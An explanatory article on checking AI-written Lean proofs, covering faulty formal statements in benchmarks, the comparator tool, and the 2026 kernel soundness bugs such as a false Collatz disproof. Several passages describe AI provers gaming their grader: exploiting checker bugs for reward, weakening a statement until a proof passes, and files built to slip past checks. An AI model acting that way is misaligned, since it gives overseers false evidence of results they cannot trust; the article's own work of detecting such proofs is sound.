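Anthropic's agents produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that models write in. At $50 per million, the list price of a comparable public model, that comes to around $300,000. Smaller projects are far cheaper. Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to have agents formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. The theorem says that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes. Before AI did most of this work, *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) argued from case studies that it was often practical for authors to include a checked proof with a paper.

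A bigger problem may be what to do with the code afterwards. Maier reports that the Riemann proof contains no comments and that Alpöge decided not to publish a prose version of more than 250,000 pages. Anthropic says most of its Fermat code is not in a form mathlib would accept. Buzzard found the unit distance code "sometimes horrible, although sometimes decent", yet after looking at the Fermat proof he concluded that AI-written formalisations are now "robust enough to be built upon". Both judgements can be right, because someone using a theorem needs to know its statement but not its proof.

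Changes to Lean can cause problems for long proofs. The Riemann proof uses version 4.33.1. When it was only hours old, some checkers supplied with version 4.36 could not process it, so Sutherland had to build other versions of them. Keeping 17 million uncommented lines working through years of updates would be a large job, probably for an AI. The alternative is to keep the old version of Lean alongside the proof, which preserves the certificate but makes the theorems awkward to combine with newer work.

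The amount of work also depends heavily on the field. Mathlib is strong in algebra and number theory, but just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, would take over 10,000 lines of new definitions, before any work on a proof. The classification of finite simple groups presents a similar difficulty. Morrison's blueprint relies on Khovanov homology, a theory used to tell knots apart, and Lean users had formalised only what Morrison calls a "tiny start" of it. In fields like these, the first person to formalise a paper also has to formalise the background theory, which others can then reuse.

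### A mathematician's own papers

In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), the analyst Mitchell Taylor describes how an ordinary researcher can use these tools. Taylor took a Lean course at ETH Zurich in autumn 2025, but he missed several lectures and says he was probably the worst student in the class. About ten hours of teaching were still enough for him to check later that an AI had stated his theorems correctly. In February 2026 Jaume de Dios Pont, who had taught the course, suggested trying the new models on their joint papers, and within a month two of the papers were in Lean. The code was very poor at first but has improved a great deal since.

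If Taylor only wants to know whether a theorem is correct, he lets the model translate it with little supervision. If he wants to understand how a proof or a field fits together, he directs the definitions and statements himself and leaves the proofs to the model. He thinks that writing everything by hand to mathlib's standard still gives the deepest understanding, because the author has to look for the best way to state and prove each result.

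Taylor also uses Lean while he is still working on a paper. A typical paper of more than 100 pages on partial differential equations, which describe things like heat and waves, divides into five or six parts that hardly depend on one another until the end, when an error in one part can spoil the whole paper. He formalises parts as he goes and treats them as "checkpoints", so he can take more risks with the rest.

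Mathlib also covered little of Taylor's area of analysis. His colleague David Muñoz-Lahoz started a shared library for Banach lattices, which are spaces of functions that have both a size and an ordering. He had the core theory in place within two months and then taught others to contribute. More than a dozen people in their research community have now verified papers of their own.

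## Reading the formal statement

Taylor can leave proofs to a model because he learned enough Lean to check that the model has stated his theorems correctly. The kernel cannot check this, so it will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Some of the Lean files OpenAI released in October, for instance, leave out their papers' main results.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

On the blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives an example that compiles without any complaint from Lean. With small changes of notation, it is:

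```
import Mathlib

def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n > 2 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The first line loads mathlib. The next one defines a statement (a Prop) called FermatClaim without asserting that it is true, so Lean requires no proof. The last line gives the statement itself: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is greater than 2, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ.

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is false. Requiring that the numbers are not all zero would not be enough to repair it, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Both a and b have to be positive:

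```
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → n > 2 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement needs no condition on c, because if a and b are positive, then aⁿ + bⁿ is positive too and cannot equal 0ⁿ.

Now suppose the author mistypes the repair as "a < 0". No natural number is less than 0, so the condition never holds, and an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this version. The mistyped repair is more dangerous than Buzzard's slip because it has a valid proof and the right name. Buzzard's slip produces a false statement, which nobody can prove, so at worst it wastes effort.

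### Faults in five collections of problems

Developers test AI provers on collections of problems already stated in Lean. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five of these collections in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (June 2026) and sorted the faults they found.

One common fault is a missing condition. A problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad starts with 997 points in a plane and colours the midpoint of every pair red. Contestants must prove there are at least 1991 red points. An early Lean version did not require the 997 points to be different, so they could all be in the same place and have only one red midpoint. It also counted each point as its own midpoint, which makes the claim slightly too easy. Evenly spaced points on a line have exactly 1991 red midpoints, but under this version they would have 1993.

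Other statements leave out part of the question. In a problem from the 1983 IMO, contestants had to prove an inequality about triangles and find the cases in which equality holds. A Lean version that several groups have used contains only the inequality.

A missing condition can also make the hypotheses contradict each other. In one problem, the sum of a_d over all divisors d of n is 2ⁿ for every positive n, and the task is to show that n divides aₙ. The sequence starts 2, 2, 6, 12. The Lean version omits the condition that n is positive. In mathlib the number 0 has an empty list of divisors, so for n = 0 the sum is 0, whereas 2⁰ is 1. No sequence satisfies the hypothesis, so any statement about such a sequence is provable, including that n never divides aₙ.

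Lean's conventions can also cause trouble. Mathlib's arithmetic functions return a value for every input, even where mathematicians would leave the result undefined. Division by zero gives 0, the square root of −1 as a real number is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 if the numbers are natural numbers. As a result, "some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is true in Lean, with x = 0. The expression 1/2 × 2 equals 1 for rational numbers but 0 for natural numbers, because division of natural numbers rounds down.

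One problem in the audit compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The right answer is that N contains all of M and one number more. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, so b² − 4b becomes 0 whenever it should be negative:

| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended value of b² − 4b + 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
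| Value in Lean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

M consists of 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. In Lean, N lacks the number 2, so M contains N instead of the other way round.

The hardest fault to see is a wrong definition behind a statement that looks right. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about Google DeepMind's collection of Lean statements, gives an example about polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The contributor's definition required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. In mathlib, however, every polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above the degree are all 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so a theorem about "polynomials with odd coefficients" would have looked right but applied to nothing.

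Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that scan Lean statements for such patterns. When a program finds a division, for example, it tries to prove that the denominator cannot be zero, and reports the division if it cannot. The programs reported 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the five collections. Most are only warnings, including 1,518 about division by zero and 796 about subtraction. For 398 findings there was also a certificate that a machine can check, such as a counterexample.

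Neither number is an error rate. The 13 versions overlap heavily, and two of them contain the same statements divided up differently. Half of the certified findings, 199, are uses of axioms in a single collection, ProverBench. These axioms are a hazard because a prover can cite one instead of proving anything, but they don't show that the problems are misstated. The largest collection, FormalMath, gives a clearer idea of how common faults are, with 141 certified findings among 5,560 problems, or about one for every 40. The programs also miss any fault that depends on what the original problem meant, so the team tried language models for those. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known mismatches in a set of 92 problems, but only 24% of its warnings were right.

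Judging these statements is hard for people too. The audit's first example of a missing condition is a textbook exercise on linear maps, whose Lean version does not require the vector space to be finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mistakenly write that the result needs this condition. The Lean version is more general than the exercise but still true, because mathlib assumes the axiom of choice, which guarantees that every subspace has a complement in any dimension.

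Faults in a formal statement can raise or lower a prover's score. The team repaired 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. One prover then solved three of the repaired statements and another solved two, though neither had solved any of the originals. In ProofNet, a collection of university exercises, an earlier team repaired statements that were too weak, and provers scored lower on the repaired set.

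### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

Checking the Fermat statement takes a minute because it involves only arithmetic, but most research theorems are about objects that mathlib doesn't define yet. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) rates 207 papers from that journal by how hard it would be to state their main theorems in Lean. Mathlib already had every definition needed for 40 of the papers, while for 30 others the definitions alone would be a major research project.

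Whoever states such a theorem has to write the missing definitions, and a reader has to check them too. Buzzard gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, which concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations. Someone has proposed adding a statement of it to DeepMind's collection, and that statement is over 10,000 lines long. Mathlib lacks some of the definitions needed to state the conjecture, including the cycle class map, which links the smaller shapes inside such a shape to its topology.

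The same problem arises with the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that already has a Lean proof. A group is a collection of transformations in which any two can be combined and each can be undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. On 26 October 2026, Axiom announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that its AI agents had written a Lean proof of 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues add in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work exposed a problem in one published argument, which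 the Lean proof avoids by using a different argument.

The theorem takes only a few lines to state, but the file imports more than 250,000 lines of code. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of these contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. According to Lean FRO's *Tau Ceti*, they come from a library that AI systems write and maintain, while people direct and review its plans. Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups.

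Definitions of this kind are easier to write than to test. A presentation specifies a group by listing generators and equations that they satisfy. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) uses presentations for most of the sporadic groups in an earlier, human-written Lean statement of the classification. A misprint in one equation could collapse a group to a single element, and the file would still compile. One participant in the discussion in Carneiro and Paz expected the sporadic groups to be easy to define but thought proving anything about the definitions would be much harder.

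Proving known facts is the best test of a definition. The smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, has 7,920 elements, so a definition of the group that gives any other number is wrong. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups, and proves the size of each and that each is simple. Size doesn't always identify a group, so Höhn needed a more detailed count to distinguish two infinite families whose groups have the same sizes.

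### What a proof shows about its statement

Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's formal statement is right. Many mistakes in formalizing a true theorem make it false, as Buzzard's mistake did with Fermat's Last Theorem, and a false statement can't be proved. A successful proof therefore rules out every mistake of that kind, but not one that makes the theorem weaker or vacuous.

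The argument works unusually well for the sporadic groups. If one of the 26 definitions described the wrong group, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and Axiom could not have proved it. Because there are exactly as many definitions as groups, the worst remaining possibility is that some of the names are swapped.

This reasoning assumes that each of those definitions describes exactly one group, that Lean's definition of a simple group is correct, and that the infinite families are no larger than they should be. A family defined too loosely could include a sporadic group whose own definition was wrong. In the extreme case, it could include every finite simple group, which would make the theorem trivial. A reader with limited time should therefore check the families before the sporadic groups.

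A successful proof is weaker evidence that the formal statement matches the intended theorem if the same AI system writes both the statement and the proof. A system that fails to prove its first version may change the statement until a proof succeeds, possibly by making the theorem too weak. If a disproof also counts as success, then success is no evidence of a match, because a mistake that makes the statement false gives the system an easy disproof.

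A surprisingly easy proof is a reason to reread the formal statement. When Harmonic's Aristotle found a simple proof for Erdős problem 124 in late 2025, people realised something was wrong with the formal version. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe that version as weaker than the question Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* mentions a different fault, an unintended extra hypothesis, and notes that Aristotle's proof did not use it.

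### Writing the statement before the proof

Much of this uncertainty disappears if people agree on the statement before anyone has a proof, as with the Riemann hypothesis. Google DeepMind opened its collection, also called Formal Conjectures, to the public in May 2025 for this purpose. It now has 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures and 2,923 are problems with known solutions. The rest are textbook facts and tests.

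Contributors wrote the early statements by hand. Most now use AI tools, but someone who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics has to review every submission. The project also encourages contributors to prove simple facts about each new definition. Trying to prove that x + 1 has odd coefficients, for example, would have exposed the faulty definition of such polynomials. DeepMind's prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements, and most of its successes reveal faults.

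*Formal Conjectures* reports 291 faulty statements that contributors have fixed. About 48% misrepresented the source, for instance by dropping a hypothesis, and another 35% involved misunderstanding how Lean represents things. Only 16 faults came from the source itself. For example, Erdős's wording of problem 728 allowed trivial solutions. Browning and colleagues report 511 merged fixes to the same collection by 2 October 2026.

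Some formal statements remain faulty after review. DeepMind's team audited a random sample of 100 statements and found 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak. Only the last three could lead to a false claim of success, but 3% is high enough to justify rereading the statement whenever someone announces a proof.

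In 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about polynomial maps, and a solution of the Hopf problem, about the six-dimensional sphere. Both questions were already in the collection, and formal proofs of the existing statements then confirmed the results. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations also uses the collection's statement, with changes only to notation and other technical details. Because people at a rival company had fixed the wording in advance, it is much less likely that OpenAI chose a convenient statement.

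AI audits can find mistakes that careful people have missed. Browning and colleagues wrote Lean statements for 50 of the *Annals* papers by hand, over ten months, and reviewed each one. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then checked the statements for them and found mistakes in the Lean versions of 11 papers. In another seven cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption. One of these theorems bounds a positive quantity above by a multiple of log ℓ, which is impossible when ℓ is 1, because log 1 is 0. The omissions were nearly all trivial, and none of the theorems was wrong in substance. By 2 October, AI provers had proved 40 of the 50 corrected statements, and nobody had found another mistake in them.

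Adamczewski and Bloom's test, FrontierMath Erdős, applies the same approach to open problems. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures because he considered them especially interesting and difficult. The statements of 50 came from Formal Conjectures. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked that they matched the original problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cautions that the organisation's staff are not Lean experts and that those 18 may contain errors. Such errors matter because a model can succeed with either a proof or a disproof. The tool comparator then checks that the submission settles exactly the statement in the test.

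In the official run, each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, while Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, and it settled three more. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

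| Problem | Erdős's question, in brief | Result | Successful attempts | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small can numbers be if all their subsets have different sums? | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours if each finite part is nearly two-colourable? | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | How many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set? | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 |
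| 548 | Does a graph with enough lines contain every tree of a given size? | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Which growth rates occur when a graph must avoid a given pattern? | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The two disproofs are the results to check for an error in the formal statement, and neither depends on one. Problem 1, for example, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The numbers 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹ have this property, and the largest of them is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by constructing, for every fixed fraction, however small, a set with this property whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ. Bloom has since reworked the argument in terms of lattices while trying to understand it, and has written informal explanations of all five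 solutions.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's results page. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The total of 17 includes solutions from any source at any cost, so it is not comparable with Astra's 3%.

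## Checking Lean code that may mislead

Even when the formal statement is right, a file can appear to prove it without doing so. *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. It calls a proof honest if its author was trying to write a valid one. An honest proof may contain mistakes and buggy tactics, but no code meant only to get around Lean's checks. A malicious proof contains code designed to mislead the user, exploit a bug or compromise the system. The manual includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this second group.

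This classification doesn't depend on what a model intends. A model trained against a grader learns to produce whatever the grader accepts, and many developers use Lean as the grader. Someone who receives a million lines of Lean code from such a model cannot tell in advance whether they exploit a fault in Lean, so it makes sense to check them as if they did.

The developers' advice became stricter during 2026. The June version of the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* already counted unreviewed AI proofs as malicious. The current version adds that people should always check a possibly malicious proof with comparator, the strictest of four checks. Both versions say that comparator should be necessary only in high-risk situations, such as competitions with large prizes. A reader who follows both pieces of advice has to treat every unreviewed AI proof as high-risk.

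### One theorem, four checks

The theorem and_swap, which proves "q and p" from "p and q", illustrates all four checks. The everyday check is to look for the double blue tick in Lean's editor. Building the file without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. For and_swap, the tick means that the proof has no gaps and no accidental bug in a tactic has affected it. It does not reveal unfinished theorems in other files.

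The second check, the command "#print axioms", does reveal them. It lists no axioms for and_swap, but it would have exposed a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that the security company Trail of Bits published in September 2026. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows the proof with blue ticks beside it. The company had found a Lean function for handling text that could give one answer by its definition and another when compiled. The two answers contradict each other, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The file set Lean to trust compiled code for one calculation, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean recorded this as a fourth axiom, with "native" in its name, besides the three standard ones. Lean's developers fixed the more dangerous part of the fault about three hours after the report, and the rest within five days.

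The third check is the program lean4checker. When Lean builds a file, it stores the finished proofs on disk, and lean4checker passes them through the kernel again. This catches theorems that a program added without sending them to the kernel, and faults in how Lean keeps track of many proofs at once. For and_swap, lean4checker reports no error.

An author can also deceive readers without interfering with the kernel, because Lean lets authors define their own notation. Suppose someone sends you a copy of and_swap in which the symbol ∧ means "or". The file proves that "p or q" implies "q or p", which is true but a different theorem. The blue tick appears, the list of axioms is empty, and lean4checker finds nothing wrong. You would notice the change in a four-line file, but in a large project it could be in any of thousands of imported files.

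Comparator catches the change because it compares the file with a statement you wrote yourself. Each check in the table also covers everything in the rows above it.

| Check | What to run | What it adds protection against | What it takes on trust | Result for and_swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue ticks | Open the file in the editor, or build it | Gaps and "sorry" in this proof; honest bugs in tactics | The statement; honest libraries without false axioms | Double tick |
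| List of axioms | "#print axioms" | Unfinished proofs elsewhere; extra axioms | The statement; honest libraries | No axioms |
| Re-checking the stored proof | lean4checker with the option "--fresh" | Theorems that bypassed the kernel; faults in Lean's record-keeping | The format of the stored files; unchanged notation; an uncompromised computer | No error |
| Comparator with external checkers | "lake comparator --paranoid" | Deliberate deception; faults in some of the kernels but not all | Your own statement; the sandbox; comparator itself | Same theorem, accepted by every kernel |

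A file you distrust, such as an unreviewed AI proof, should go straight to comparator instead of through these checks in order. The first three checks involve building the file, which runs any programs its author put there. A determined attacker could use those programs to tamper with the computer, and no later check on that computer could be trusted. The tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, therefore requires that the user has never tried to compile the suspect file.

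### How comparator judges a proof

The person who wants the theorem proved writes a challenge file, which contains the statement with "sorry" in place of a proof. The person or AI system that claims to have a proof supplies a solution file. Comparator then takes these steps:

1. It builds the challenge file in a sandbox, a restricted environment where a program can change little besides the project's own build folder. It exports the result as plain data.
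2. It does the same with the solution file.
3. It checks that the theorem has the same statement in both exports, including every definition the statement depends on.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms the challenger allowed.
5. It passes the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, with the option "--paranoid", through several independently written ones.

The version of and_swap with the altered symbol fails at step 3, because ∧ still means "and" in the challenge file. The later steps are safer than an ordinary build, because the exported data contains no program that could run and interfere with them.

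When a challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in, somebody has to read that definition as well as run Comparator. Comparator's documentation gives an example in which the solver must supply a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The challenger expects "true" or "false", but the solver could supply the hypothesis itself, since every statement is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this worthless answer.

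The Lean FRO built comparator for the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve olympiad problems. Lean FRO's *About* says comparator launched in June 2026. Jason Rute had described what such a tool should guarantee a year earlier, in the discussion in Carneiro and Paz. He wanted people to treat any failure like a kernel bug, as "something people are shocked about" and that the developers quickly fix. Within two months of the launch, the developers had to fix such a failure.

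### What comparator leaves on trust

The Lean Language Reference lists six assumptions that remain after a proof has passed comparator:

- Lean's logic is sound.
- Comparator's own code works correctly.
- The sandbox is secure. This is a real concern, since the documentation tells users to add a protective command because of a known weakness in the sandboxing program.
- No single bug affects all the kernels at once.
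- The statement in the challenge file is correct and not misleading.
- The user has met all the conditions for using comparator. The developers added this item after June.

The fourth assumption is too weak. Two kernels can accept the same false proof because of two different bugs, as happened in July 2026. A user needs at least one of the kernels to reject any given false proof.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

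The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive computer searches have found no exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof in Lean, which he had produced with AI assistance. It exploited a soundness bug, a fault that lets a proof assistant accept a proof of something untrue. The disproof did not use "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it, as did nanoda, an external checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

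Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported it to Lean's developers. This showed that the fault was in the software and was unrelated to the Collatz conjecture. Anyone could have used the same bug to "prove" the conjecture. According to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the developers had a fix ready an hour after the report and released it the same day.

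The kernel was missing a check on part of one complicated kind of definition. Ordinary Lean source could not trigger the bug, because another part of Lean makes the same check before the code reaches the kernel. De Moura stresses that the bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

Nanoda did make the check that the kernel omitted, but an out-of-date version accepted the false disproof because of an unrelated bug of its own. Bailey's project had fixed that bug about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggests that the two bugs were found so close together because models had recently become good enough to find them.

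Comparator would not have stopped the disproof if it had used only the official kernel. The release notes for the repaired version, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), therefore advise people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

### More bugs in the same month

There were other soundness bugs that summer. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and the developers fixed on 22 July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) adds three more from the review that followed the Collatz case. One of these could affect people using comparator without external checkers. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three bugs he had found with the company's internal models, and the developers fixed those by 21 August.

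That makes eight soundness bugs in a month. Carneiro notes that nobody reported any in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. Lean 3 may not have been any safer, though, because nobody was searching its kernel with models as capable as these.

The table shows how two external checkers performed on the Collatz bug and Selsam's three bugs. The results for Selsam's bugs come from the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is a checker written in Lean.

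| Where the official kernel went wrong | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| A missing check on definitions (the Collatz case) | Did not have this bug, but an old version accepted the disproof because of another | Had the same bug |
| The way it stored the results of earlier comparisons | Rejected both false proofs | Not reported |
| A test of whether something is a statement | Accepted the false proof | Probably not affected |
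| Memory management | Not affected | Not reported |

Neither external checker was reliable in every case. But for each of the four bugs, the current version of at least one checker rejects the false proof or probably would. This is good evidence for using several checkers, provided people keep them up to date.

### Can repairs keep up with AI?

In Xena, Kevin Buzzard describes two views of Lean code that he thinks are too simple. Some people consider any theorem with Lean code definitely correct. Others argue that a Lean check is worth little because Lean has had a soundness bug, probably has more, and will face AI systems that exploit them.

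de Moura (2026), one of Lean's developers, says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean, including its kernel. Selsam used OpenAI's models to find bugs and reported them, but a model in training could come across a bug and exploit it for reward. Lean's developers can't repair such a bug quickly if nobody has noticed it.

An AI system that searches for loopholes also weakens the usual argument for a second checker, which is that two programs that fail at random will almost never fail on the same proof. A system searching for an invalid proof that both will accept needs only one bug in each and a way to use them together. The Collatz disproof combined two bugs in this way. A third or fourth checker makes the search harder, but adds less protection than multiplying small probabilities would suggest.

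Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the trouble starts with Lean's design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) prefers an approach that Robin Milner developed half a century ago, in which only the kernel's own functions can create an object of the type "theorem". A program cannot forge a theorem, so the system does not need to keep the proof. Lean stores every proof as a term, which takes a lot of memory, and Paulson thinks systems of this kind also end up with too much in the kernel. He would rather assume as little as possible and derive the rest. The Collatz bug supports this criticism, because it was in the kernel's built-in rules for complicated definitions. Paulson adds that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

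Storing proofs is supposed to let independent programs check them. Paulson wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a kernel had missed, and he compared stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere, only for it to break down when you need it. Three weeks later, nanoda rejected both of the false proofs that an OpenAI agent had built from one of Selsam's bugs. This is only a partial counterexample, because Selsam already knew about the bug. Storing proofs also lets anyone recheck old ones after the developers have repaired the kernel.

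There is good evidence that these bugs did not damage existing mathematics. Selsam's three bugs need deliberately constructed input and do not arise from ordinary source code, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). None of the release notes or postmortems reports that an accepted theorem turned out to be false. All of mathlib has also passed a check by a new kernel that has been proved correct.

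That kernel is con-leche, which Claude wrote in Lean under Breitner's close supervision. Claude also proved that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel like the one behind the Collatz case. Carneiro is working on a similar proof for lean4lean, but it did not yet cover the kind of definition involved in that case. De Moura thinks completing the proof would have revealed the bug.

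Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so the argument is somewhat circular. A soundness bug in that kernel could in principle have let a false proof through. This seems unlikely, because Breitner supervised the work and only deliberately constructed input triggers the known bugs. Anyone still worried can run the proof through nanoda, which shares no code with the official kernel.

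Con-leche could also give wrong answers if Lean's compiler or the supporting code it runs on were faulty. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and used the tool Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. Rust's compiler is very unlikely to have the same fault as Lean's. Con-leche is also fast, checking all of mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

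Both kernels come with Lean, along with nanoda and lean4lean. Since version 4.35, the command "lake check --paranoid" re-checks a project with all of them and with a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. In its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027, Lean FRO (2026) says external checking must become routine for every user. It also plans an option that leaves the kernel out of the build, so that checking becomes a separate step and people can see which checks they have run.

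The bugs of 2026 hardly matter for a proof that a person wrote in good faith, but they matter much more for AI-generated code. An up-to-date comparator with several kernels now protects against all the known bugs. Nobody knows how many others remain, although a false proof would now have to pass con-leche too.

### A bet on the next false proof

In 2026, after the Collatz case, two specialists in formal verification publicly bet 256 dollars on whether an AI-generated proof would soon deceive experts for longer than that one had. The loser will pay the money to a charity of the winner's choice. One of them wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets all these conditions:

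- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time discussing it on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, for example because it claims an important result.
- The proof passes comparator.
- It is flawed, either because it exploits a fault in Lean or because its formal statement is subtly wrong.
- At least 48 hours pass before anyone discovers the flaw.

Both expect more soundness bugs and expect AI systems to exploit them, but they disagree about whether people would notice in time. One, a researcher in formal methods, expects experts to be deceived and argues that AI companies have a strong financial incentive to train models on theorem proving, because a program can check the answers. Training of this kind has repeatedly produced models that cheat.

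The other specialist writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, and has seen how easily they can change what Lean code means, but still expects the community to catch a false proof, because code that interferes with Lean's workings needs distinctive commands that people can search for. Experts can also inspect comparator's exported data in many ways without running the author's code. For instance, if you write out the faulty definition from the Collatz files as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it immediately.

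Suspicious code is easiest to find in a short file. Even the specialist who expects it to be found quickly worries about a small exploit inside an enormous proof, and AI systems now write proofs of many millions of lines. A misleading statement may be even more dangerous. Some reviewed statements in Formal Conjectures were too weak, and comparator would accept a correct proof of any of them. Under the bet's terms, such a flaw counts as much as a kernel bug.

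The bet appears to be unsettled. Its one-year period cannot end before late July 2027, and none of the bugs described here meets the terms. The Collatz disproof came too early, and Selsam reported his bugs to the developers instead of presenting them as new theorems.

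## What was and was not checked in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model on GitHub. Some came with a Lean proof of their main theorem, some with a Lean proof of something else, and more than half with no Lean code. A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. By mid-November nobody had systematically checked what the Lean code proved.

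### What OpenAI released

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Each group concerns one problem. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and another 27% (about 100) as solved in special cases. Ninety of the problems are on an AI-generated list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

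The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems and fully solved about 6%. Leech and colleagues call this "insanely impressive" but note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%.

The number of failed attempts affects how far the published results can be trusted. Suppose that 3,600 attempts ended in a wrong proof and that OpenAI's screening missed 1% of those. About 36 of the 372 published results would then be wrong. The real number could be far lower, because a model can report that it failed instead of giving a wrong proof, but that number also depends on how OpenAI separated correct answers from wrong ones. A proof checked in Lean avoids this problem, provided the formal statement matches the claimed result.

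Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. If so, nobody was steering the model and following the argument as it developed, so many of these papers may have had no human reader until someone at OpenAI opened the finished file.

The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, or roughly 1,100 hours for all 372 results. A person refereeing the 722 papers at the usual pace would need at least five times that total.

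### The evidence that came with the papers

OpenAI's announcement of 6 October, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, lists the material published alongside the papers. The company released Lean versions of "many" of the proofs and promised more. It also released estimates of the computing used, figures on how many problems the model had attempted, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. According to Leech and colleagues, only those ten results came with the prompts.

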